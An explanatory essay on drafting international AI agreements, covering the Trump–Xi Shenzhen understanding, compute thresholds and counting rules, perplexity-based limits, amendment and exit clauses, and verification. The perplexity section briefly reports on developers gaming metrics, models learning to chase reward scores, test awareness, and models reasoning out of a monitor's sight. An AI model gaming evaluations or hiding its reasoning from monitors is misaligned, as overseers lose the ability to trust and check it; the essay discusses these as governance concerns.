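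A party that dislikes the ordinary meaning must therefore first make the text look ambiguous, and then find support for its own reading in the record. Sofaer did both. The American record was a poor defence against this because it consisted largely of one side's notes on what the other side seemed to accept, and two careful readers drew opposite conclusions from it.

A joint record is much better. The negotiators can agree on a page of examples of acts the text permits and forbids, and attach it to the treaty so that it becomes part of the context for interpreting it. They should be careful about what else they put in writing, because if one side proposes "including lasers" and then drops the words to save time, the other can later cite this as evidence that the treaty does not cover lasers.

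### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, in an interview about their understanding on military AI, Scott Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", Reuters reported. "SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

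The Chinese account was different. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The newspaper did not mention military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described Beijing's official summary in much the same way. Beijing could therefore say later that it had accepted a general principle and nothing about particular weapons.

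The Vienna Convention covers written treaties, so it doesn't govern an understanding that two leaders reached in conversation. Its method for interpreting treaties still helps show how widely Bessent's words could be read.

| What the military does | Humans in "any" decision | Humans in "major" actions only | Only superintelligence counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sends fuel trucks to a base without asking anyone | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
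| A ship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile | Barred | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A drone picks and attacks its own target in a border skirmish | Barred | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| AI starts a bombing campaign by itself | Barred | Barred | Allowed, unless the AI is superintelligent |
| An officer approves 200 targets chosen by AI in ten minutes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

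Neither government probably meant the strictest reading, because navies have used automatic guns against missiles for decades. Bessent's two phrases together probably mean that humans would take some part in every military decision and would have to keep real control in major actions. But he weakened this later in the interview by summarising the agreement as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

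"Superintelligence" could cause the same trouble as the word "currently" in the ABM Treaty. Bessent almost certainly used it to mean AI in general, but most researchers use it for systems far more capable than people. A later American government that used the word as researchers do could say that the understanding applies only to machines that nobody has built.

The last row contains the most serious gap. The officer has three seconds for each target, yet counts as "involved" under every reading of the text. A stricter text might state that, except to intercept incoming missiles, no computer system may release a weapon unless a commander has examined and approved that particular target. This wording specifies an act and a person, and doesn't need the words "major" or "superintelligence". But the two governments might never have agreed to it, and certainly not in an hour. Sometimes parties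 can agree only on vague wording, but they should at least know that they are accepting it.

### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers call a precise command a rule and a broad one a standard. "No training run above 10^26 FLOP" is a rule, and "no dangerously capable models" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow compared the work each involves. A rule takes more work to write, because the drafters must decide in advance what it should cover, while a standard takes more work to apply, because somebody has to decide what it requires in each case. Rules therefore save work overall when the same question comes up often.

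Kaplow was writing about domestic law, where a judge eventually decides what a standard means. Agreements between states on AI often have no judge, and without one each government interprets a standard for itself. Rules are therefore more valuable in these agreements than in domestic law. Rules are also more valuable when the alternative is a standard about a person's state of mind, such as "intentionally" in OpenAI's surveillance clause, because the other party can rarely find out what someone intended.

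Rules have drawbacks too. They prohibit some harmless conduct, miss some harmful conduct, and show everyone exactly how far they can go. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the number of battleships, but it limited only the size of cruisers, to 10,000 tons each, and navies soon started building cruisers of that size.

The most precise obligations are almost impossible to reinterpret. The naval treaty, for example, listed the ships to be scrapped by name, as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out. That text, one of the most detailed drafts of an AI treaty available, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Drafters of an AI treaty cannot list future models by name, so they need a description that will still work for models nobody has designed yet.

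### From "dangerously capable" to 10^26 FLOP

Suppose two governments have agreed in principle that "neither party shall permit dangerously capable models". Either could accept this wording and later permit any model by reinterpreting "dangerously capable". To make the obligation harder to reinterpret, the drafter has to make five choices, preferably in order.

**The regulated act.** "Permit" could refer to training a model, storing it, selling it or using it. Training is the best act to regulate because it comes first and needs a lot of equipment. A rule on training leaves out models that already exist, so the drafter needs to say whether anyone may train them further. MIRI's draft treats all further training of an older model as "post-training" and gives it a lower limit.

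**The quantity measured.** The governments could measure a model's abilities, but they would get the answer only after the model existed. A developer can estimate computation before it starts. For an ordinary language model, the number of operations in the main phase of training is roughly

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The obligation now bans training any model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

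**The counting rule.** After pretraining, the main phase of training, developers use fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning. They may also train on synthetic data (text written by another model). The project below is invented but realistic.

| Stage | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
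| Fine-tuning | 0.5 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Writing the synthetic data | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^26 |

The project is legal if synthetic data doesn't count and illegal if it does. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention synthetic data. MIRI counts any process that optimises a model's parameters. Read literally, that excludes generating synthetic data, because the model that generates it doesn't change. All four stages in the example should count, since a developer could otherwise move work from a counted stage to an uncounted one.

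Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the answers of a large "teacher", is harder to write a rule for. If all the compute used to train the teacher counts towards the student's total, a simple translation program that learned from a large model could break the limit. If none of it counts, developers can use little compute to transfer the abilities of a model from before the agreement to new ones. A reasonable compromise is to count the compute used to produce the teacher's answers and train the student, and to require separate permission to distil from any model above the threshold.

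The count also has to include all of a model's training, starting with its first run. Otherwise a developer could stop at 9 × 10^25 operations, declare the run finished and start a "new" run from the result. The drafter should also define an operation, because chips can calculate at different levels of precision. MIRI converts all operations to a common 16-bit format, or uses the raw count if that is higher.

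A counting rule can work without being accurate. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union counted a heavy bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. Both sides knew the figure was wrong, but they could count bombers and had no grounds to argue about what was inside them.

**Unforeseen cases.** The ABM negotiators expected new technology and agreed to discuss it, but they didn't say what the parties could do before the discussion produced a result. MIRI handles new training methods better by covering "gradient-based or other search/learning methods", which describes what the process does rather than how people do it now. MIRI's limits still don't cover everything, because a finished model can also become more capable if it uses more computation on each answer. To help with such cases, the parties could agree that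 any new technique that substantially raises a model's abilities falls under the ban until they decide otherwise.

MIRI's draft agreement would create an international agency to decide unclear cases. Developers would report every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before starting it. The agency could refuse a run if it did not get enough access to the data, and it could also order a pause. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove the developer's intent. Two governments without such an agency could each appoint one expert to a technical panel, with a chair from a third country. Their agreement should set a deadline for the panel's decision and require the developer to wait for it.

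The clause might now read:

> Neither party shall permit anyone in its territory to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes all training of the model, at any stage and by any method, and all operations that other models use to produce its training data. Distillation from a model above this limit requires the panel's permission. A new technique that substantially increases a model's abilities also requires the panel's permission until the parties agree on a rule for it. The panel decides doubtful cases within 30 days, and the developer shall not proceed until the panel has decided.

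This wording is longer and clumsier than the original sentence, and words such as "substantially" can still be disputed. But most disputes about it now have a definite answer or someone who can give one. Inspectors would still have to verify how many operations a developer actually used.

### How fast the threshold loses its meaning

The clause is precise about computation, but the governments were worried about capability, and the relationship between them keeps changing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. This progress also lets a developer reach a higher level with the same computation.

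*What's going on with AI progress and trends* (May 2025) estimated the overall gain at about 4.5 times a year on useful tasks such as programming, higher than the usual figure of 3. If the yearly gain is g, a developer who needs 10^26 FLOP for a model today will need only 10^26 / g^t for an equally capable model after t years.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
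|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 4.5 times | 2.2 × 10^25 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |

If the computation needed to train a model of a given strength falls by a factor of 4.5 each year, it falls tenfold in about 18 months. After two years, a developer could legally train a model as strong as one that would have needed 2 × 10^27 FLOP, twenty times the limit, when the agreement was signed. This would happen without any change to the clause's wording or interpretation.

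These estimates are rough, and *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher one for reproducing a capability that some model already has. At that rate, a developer would need less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP after one year. The higher estimate matters more to a government worried about imitators, and the lower ones matter more to a government worried about the best models in the world.

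A limit on computation would do little to stop the algorithmic improvements that erode it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computation researchers needed to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow such discoveries dramatically.

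The threshold in the example is already out of date. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He argued that the 10^26 threshold also left the break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic has wanted since June to lower the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal more believable.

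backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, noted that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, and called it really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. If a strong model needs so little, a group with unmonitored chips could train one. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers "most" models, so the very strongest ones may have used more. He is right about the wording, but even on his reading a 10^26 limit would miss models that many governments would want it to cover.

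The limit would have to fall by a factor of 4.5 every year, or whatever the true rate is, to keep its original meaning. The parties can agree in advance on a procedure for updating the limit. They could also measure something closer to capability.

### The proposal to measure perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested such a measure on 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen before. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which they also call the loss:

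loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private test data, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

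He proposed that developers agree on limits they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up this idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which developers could relax as safety methods improved. They would base shared thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations, but admitted that interpreting the standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

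Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP as a measure because a better algorithm lowers the loss even if the developer uses no more computation. Developers can also measure it before they begin reinforcement learning. But the proposal leaves several drafting choices open. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that the proposal did not specify what the milestone for going further would be, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

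The counting rule is the most difficult of these. Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, and the average loss per token depends on the division. Suppose a model's total loss on a 1,000-byte text is 200. If its developer divides the text into 250 tokens, the average is 0.8. With 200 longer tokens it is 1.0, although the model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model directly with OpenAI's only because it used the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Microsoft suggested dividing by bytes in future, which would give 0.2 in both cases, but the result would still depend on the choice of test text.

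Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures, called loss an excellent research tool, and gave three reasons why it would be a bad basis for a limit. His figures also illustrate the comparison problem. Anthropic's best public model has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's data and OpenAI's has 0.761 on OpenAI's data, but these losses don't show which model is better.

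His first objection is that loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with a capability index that combines many tests. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account in the Chinese technology press, gives the numbers for OpenAI's older models.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
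| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. This is strong evidence against using loss alone. But Pachocki had already conceded the point in his original post, where he asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements".

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily game the measure. They could change how they finish pretraining, add other training goals or use a test text in an unfamiliar format, and the loss would look worse while the finished product worked just as well. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer loses almost nothing by scoring badly. To look weak on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie.

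That contrast is less convincing for models that a company uses only internally. The developer has no customers to disappoint, and it could test the model on a low setting and use it on a high one. The index also needs counting rules. 机器之心 pointed out that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's in the public one.

The remaining objection is that if an agreement limits only pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, much as navies turned to cruisers. Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger pretrained models behaved better. The misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest of four recent models to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan admitted that this evidence is preliminary, since the largest model was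 also the most aware that it might be in a test. OpenAI's serious counterargument is that models with a lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies therefore want several measures, and they disagree mostly about which should come first.

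For a drafter, how the measures combine matters more than their order. If the obligation applies only when a model crosses every threshold, a developer can escape it by holding down one score, whereas a trigger that needs only one threshold forces the developer to hold down every score, which is much harder to do without making the model worse. A one-threshold trigger would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3. It would also catch some harmless models, so the parties would need a quick way to exempt them. An outside body should choose the test text and keep it secret, because a developer that picks its own text can change its score without training a different model.

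## Setting the rules for amendment, delay and exit

Better algorithms make any compute threshold less effective, so the parties to an AI agreement will eventually have to change theirs. If the agreement has no procedure for this, a party that wants a new threshold must demand it, and the other side can ask for something in return. A procedure agreed in advance should remove much of that leverage, though it might also encourage demands that no party would otherwise have made. Mostly indirect evidence from older treaties and contracts suggests that planning for change helps on balance.

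### How often treaties plan for change

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection. The agreements date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. The figures come from two chapters of Koremenos (2016), *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* and the opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*.

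| Term in the agreement | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal clause | 70% |
| Escape clause | 19% |
| Limited duration | More than half (over 80% of economic agreements) |
| None of these | About 6% |

Koremenos discusses renegotiation clauses together with expiry dates. The two often have the same effect, because parties that want to continue an agreement after it expires have to negotiate again. She found in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) that states use expiry dates more when they are less certain about the future.

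The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with growing harvests wanted room to expand. They settled on quotas that would expire, and negotiated new ones in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% over that time. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that without the expiry date the fight over quotas would have been intractable. A government that is behind in AI today is in much the same position as the African exporters, and may accept a limit for three years that it would never accept permanently.

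Expiry dates also seem to speed up the original talks. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements with no expiry date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term agreements.

These numbers show what negotiators choose, which is weaker evidence for a drafter than data on what works. Some states may ask for an escape clause because they already expect to use it. The coffee agreement was also unusual because the United States supported it mainly to keep Latin American countries on its side in the Cold War.

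### Why Latin American concessions came apart

A better test needs contracts that the parties reopened. J. Luis Guasch's *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004) covers more than 1,000 concessions that Latin American and Caribbean governments granted between 1985 and 2000. Under a concession, a private company runs a road, port or water system for a fixed period, usually 15 to 30 years.

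The parties renegotiated 30% of these contracts, or 41.5% excluding telecommunications, where governments mostly sold the companies outright. The figure was 74% in water and sanitation. The first renegotiation came, on average, only 2.2 years after the award. Slides by Benitez give a later figure of 68% for the whole region, so renegotiation did not become less common with experience.

| More renegotiation | Share | Less renegotiation | Share |
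|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator in place | 61% | Regulator in place | 17% |
| Contract required particular investments | 70% | Contract set performance targets | 18% |
| Lowest price to users won the bid | 60% | Highest payment to the government won | 11% |
| Cap on prices | 42% | Regulated rate of return | 13% |
| Rules written in the contract | 40% | Rules written in a law | 17% |

Many companies seem to have bid low to win and then asked for better terms. Companies alone made 61% of the requests to renegotiate, and governments alone made 26%. Prices rose in 62% of the renegotiated contracts, and in 69% the company got more time to invest. Contracts that governments negotiated with a single company, without competitive bidding, were renegotiated only 8% of the time. Guasch attributes this to the generous terms those companies had already obtained, so a low rate of renegotiation can mean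 that one side gave away too much at the start.

This only partly supports the claim that a planned route for change reduces unplanned reopening. None of the features in the table is a review clause, and Guasch did not count scheduled price reviews as renegotiation. If a contract leads a party to raise a demand at a scheduled review instead of outside it, his count falls even if the price changes by just as much. A drafter may be happy with that, because both sides had accepted the route, but it means the study can't show whether planning reduces the total amount of change.

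The features also overlap. Water contracts, for instance, might have had both more investment requirements and weaker regulators. The finding about regulators is the most reliable, because *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, a statistical study of 307 water and transport projects in five countries, also found it important to have a regulator in place when awarding the contract.

That finding carries over to AI fairly well. A regulator gives both sides somewhere to take a complaint before it becomes a threat, and a technical panel can do the same for two governments, though with less authority because no state has to obey it. The finding about investments is also useful, because a duty to use a particular method goes out of date faster than a duty to achieve a result, and a compute limit is closer to a duty to use a method. Drafters who choose a compute limit should expect to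 revise it often.

Guasch's timing doesn't suit AI agreements. He advised governments to refuse the first price review for at least five years unless a listed event occurred. A compute limit left unchanged for five years would be more than 200 times too loose, even at the lower estimate of software progress. His proposal to charge a fee for each renegotiation request, refunded if the request succeeds, would work however fast the technology changes.

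### When changed circumstances excuse a state

A state with no clause to rely on can argue under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention that circumstances have changed, but the conditions are strict. The change must be fundamental, and the parties must not have foreseen it. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state cannot use the article against a treaty that sets a boundary, or where its own breach caused the change. A state that meets every condition may leave the treaty or suspend it, but the article gives it no right to better terms.

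Hungary argued that changed circumstances entitled it to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. It cited the end of communism, the project's falling economic value and new knowledge about environmental damage. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997. It said that new environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseeable, and that the treaty's articles allowed the parties to take it into account. A procedure for adjusting a treaty therefore makes it harder to leave on the grounds that circumstances have changed.

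An AI agreement would rarely meet the conditions, because a clause for updating the threshold would prove that the parties had foreseen better models and algorithms. A discovery that let anyone train a dangerous model on a laptop would be a stronger case, because it would make limits on large data centres pointless, although people have predicted such a discovery too.

Under Article 56, a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal is presumed not to allow it. A government that feels trapped may stop complying, so most negotiators include an exit clause.

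### How the EU postponed its own deadlines

The EU's AI Act is a law rather than an agreement, but companies and citizens planned around its dates, and the EU changed them days before the most important one. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed those duties.

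| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025, mainly because companies could not yet find out how to comply. The technical standards, the guidance and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were all late. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeping the original date risked a significant and unjustified increase in costs. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save between €68 million and €204 million a year, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament.

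Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Until then, a careful company had to prepare for both that deadline and the postponed one.

Digital rights groups objected to the delay and to the way the EU made it. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* warned that powerful actors could treat implementation as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". ECNL's *AI Omnibus* criticised the Commission for making substantive changes without a proper impact assessment or public consultation. The Commission had answered such criticism by calling its amendments technical, but that description is hard to accept for a change that delays legal protection for job applicants and borrowers by 16 months.

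The delay was defensible, because a company can't sensibly certify a product against an unfinished standard. But the EU and its member states were responsible for much of the lateness, and late standards are common. The drafters could have written in 2024 that the duties would begin some months after the standards were ready, and no later than a fixed date.

The Commission proposed that in 2025. For stand-alone systems, the duties would have started six months after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were available, and for products, twelve months after. The dates now in the law would have been the latest possible. The Council, which represents the member states, and Parliament's committees preferred fixed dates. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, had asked for the same two dates. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the lawmakers chose the latest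 dates in the Commission's proposal, so the duties will start no earlier even if the standards are ready in January 2027.

The delay will also have a permanent effect. A company that puts a system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design stays the same. The extra sixteen months will therefore allow more systems to become exempt. Companies that prepared on time lost some of their advantage over those that waited, and they may wait themselves next time.

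The Omnibus also changed much more than the timetable. It relaxed a duty to train staff in using AI, moved machinery largely under separate rules, and banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. Some of these changes were good, but once lawmakers opened the text to fix a date, anyone with another complaint had a chance to add it. The Act's scheduled reviews didn't prevent this because nobody had planned for the start date to slip.

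### Clauses for change, suspension and exit

A scheduled review gives the parties a known date for raising complaints, so they have less reason to raise them in between. But each party can save up demands and trade one against another, as happened with the Omnibus. Drafters can reduce this risk by listing the subjects of the review and requiring evidence some weeks beforehand.

Numbers and technical definitions belong in an annex that the parties can amend with a lower voting threshold, because if every change needs consensus, one member can block them all. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of countries coordinates export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, works by consensus, and Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Changes to core duties should still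 require unanimity, which protects a party from being bound by an obligation it never accepted, though it also lets any party demand concessions for its vote. The agreement should cap how far a single vote can move a number in the annex, because a majority that can raise a compute limit a thousandfold can in effect abolish the duty without amending the main text.

Escape clauses are for emergencies, such as a government needing a larger model than the agreement allows to defend its networks during a cyberattack. They prevent a temporary problem from ending the whole agreement. However, if a party gives up nothing by using them, parties will claim emergencies too often. World Trade Organization rules let a country temporarily restrict a harmful surge of imports, but it must try to agree on compensation with the exporters it hurts.

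The right concession to require for suspending the limit depends on what the party would otherwise do. Suppose that suspending the limit is worth 10 to a government in ordinary times and 60 in an emergency, and that it would lose 50 by breaking the agreement outright. If the required concession were 5, it would suspend the limit constantly. If it were 55, the government would break the agreement in an emergency rather than use the clause. A concession of 30 gives it a reason to wait for an emergency and then use the clause. For an AI agreement, the concession might be extra inspections and a matching cut in computation later.

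Notice periods stop a party from leaving immediately and give the others time to persuade it to stay or to prepare for its exit. Earlier scholars expected long notice periods to reduce free-riding, where one country enjoys the benefits of others' restraint (Peacock 2020, *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement*). But a party can announce its withdrawal just to gain leverage, then cancel it once the others make concessions. It can also avoid the notice period by calling its exit something else. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, although the treaty provided for withdrawal and not for suspension. The United States also suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal. An exit clause should therefore state whether a party may suspend the agreement, on what grounds and for how long.

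Expiry dates made the coffee quotas acceptable, but they also favor the side that needs the agreement less, which can stall until the last week and then ask for more. Expiry dates can also become a reason to abandon a deal early. American critics of the 2015 Iran deal often complained that several of its limits would lapse after 10 or 15 years. One partial remedy is to keep the old terms in force for six months after the expiry date if talks have begun.

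Two simpler clauses govern what happens between formal changes. The first allows only a signed document to change the text, so a party can't claim that an email, an interview or a phone call altered the deal. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court enforced such a clause against a tenant who said that its landlord had agreed by phone to reschedule overdue payments. The clause can hurt a party that misses a deadline after being casually told not to worry about it, because the other party can still enforce the deadline. Courts can protect someone who relied on a clear assurance, but governments usually have no court to go to.

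The other clause requires both sides to keep performing while they talk. This removes the threat to stop work, which did much of the damage in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But it also gives the party that prefers the existing terms a strong reason to prolong the talks indefinitely, so the clause needs a deadline and a rule for what applies after it passes.

### The draft AI treaty's rules for change and exit

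MIRI's draft treaty uses several of these devices. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and lets an international agency change that limit. In an emergency, the agency's director can change it at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. If the Council does not reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of members present and voting.

This is fast enough for AI, but it may make the limit too easy to change. The Council has 15 members and can meet with 10, so six votes can be enough. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have guaranteed seats but no veto, so the United States and China could both be outvoted on how large their models may be, which neither is likely to accept. The draft also requires the same majority to loosen the limit as to tighten it. Fundamental changes to the purpose of an article need a formal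 amendment, but the draft does not specify how far the limit can rise before the increase counts as such a change.

A formal amendment needs the support of a third of the parties to be considered, and then the acceptance of all parties. If the Council recommends the amendment, a state that does not respond within 90 days is counted as accepting it. This stops governments from blocking a change just by responding slowly, though some would have to object only because their parliaments need more than 90 days. A conference would review the whole treaty every three years, which is a long time in AI but reasonable for core duties, since the agency can adjust the numbers in between.

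The treaty has no expiry date. A state may leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Arms control treaties have long used this test, and each state applies it for itself. The state must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must either place its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment under the agency's control or make them permanently unusable.

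MIRI wants this rule because a country could otherwise build up its computing power as a member in good standing and then leave to train whatever it liked. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. But a government determined to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to ship its chips abroad before leaving. The rule would mainly give the other members early warning, because a refusal to surrender the chips would show what the departing state intended. The rule could also discourage countries from joining. A less drastic version would put the chips under seal during the notice period and let the other members buy them.

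### A schedule for updating a compute threshold

The clause drafted earlier for two governments set a limit of 10^26 operations and created a panel of three experts, one from each government and a chair from a third country. An annex could set out how the limit changes.

When the governments sign, the panel chooses a secret set of tests and a reference model trained with about 10^26 operations. Each year it looks for the smallest amount of computation anyone has used to train a model that does equally well on the tests. That amount becomes the proposed limit.

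| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The panel proposes a limit each year, by two votes out of three. Either government may ask for an early review once a year. |
| Evidence | Developers submit training records and let the panel test their models. The panel publishes its reasoning 60 days before the vote. |
| Lowering the limit | The proposal takes effect unless both governments reject it. No cut may exceed a factor of 6 in one year. |
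| Raising the limit | Both governments must agree. |
| No valid proposal, or both reject it | The limit falls to a third of its old value, unless both governments sign a different figure. |
| Emergency | The chair may lower the limit for 30 days. After that, at least one government must support the change until the next annual vote. |

Here is how three years might go.

| Year | What the panel finds | How the governments vote | Limit |
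|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The reference model needed 10^26 | Both accept | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | A match with 2.5 × 10^25 | One rejects the cut | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | Too few records to decide | No vote | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | The best match needs 1.0 × 10^25 | One refuses to raise the limit | 8.3 × 10^24 |

In the first year, one government's objection alone cannot stop a cut that the evidence supports. In the second, developers gain little by withholding their records, because the limit falls anyway. The default cut turns out to be slightly too deep, but the third year's vote leaves it in place. The governments might reasonably prefer a default that corrects itself, but a developer could then get a higher limit by hiding its most efficient methods.

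Any default favours somebody, and this one favours the government that wants tighter limits, because it can let a vote fail without losing out. The other government will notice this before it signs, and may insist on a smaller automatic cut or a chair from a country it trusts. The two sides should settle this in the original talks, when both can still walk away with little loss.

The annex also needs a rule for training runs already under way, or developers will start as many as they can just before each cut. It could let a run continue for up to 90 days after the cut, but only if the developer had registered it before the panel published its proposal.

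At the default rate, the limit would fall from 10^26 to 10^24 in a little over four years. By then far more organisations could afford to break it, and inspectors would have many more computers to watch. The governments could agree to meet once the limit reaches 10^25, which would leave them about two years to find another form of control. MIRI proposes restricting research into more efficient algorithms as well, so that the limit doesn't have to keep falling. Governments would find that much harder to accept than a compute limit, because it would restrict what scientists may study and publish.

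## Verifying compliance with an AI agreement

A compute limit restrains a government only if other governments can tell whether it is complying. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no known procedure for checking compliance. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, nine days after the summit, that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

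Verification, the procedures for checking whether another party is doing what it agreed to do, helps prevent reopening because it can settle disputes of fact. For example, inspectors may be able to establish whether a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations or 2 × 10^26. Verification also removes an excuse for reopening, because without inspections, a government that is tired of a limit can say that the other side is probably cheating and nobody can contradict it.

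Inspectors can't settle what a word in an agreement means. They might establish that a drone chose its own target, but not whether the skirmish was a "major" operation. They also can't stop a party from openly demanding new terms. Wasil and colleagues recount that international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the 2015 nuclear deal when the United States left it in 2018. The Trump administration wanted a deal that also covered Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts. The inspectors' reports did make it harder to present the withdrawal as a response to cheating.

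A party can also shut down inspections. Russia stopped inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022, six months before it suspended the treaty. Russia and the United States both said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but neither could properly check whether the other did.

### What inspectors have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that a developer's reports of its computing work are accurate, that the reported work follows the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no large hidden data centres. A cheater will exploit the weakest check, so closely monitoring known data centres achieves little if nobody looks for hidden ones.

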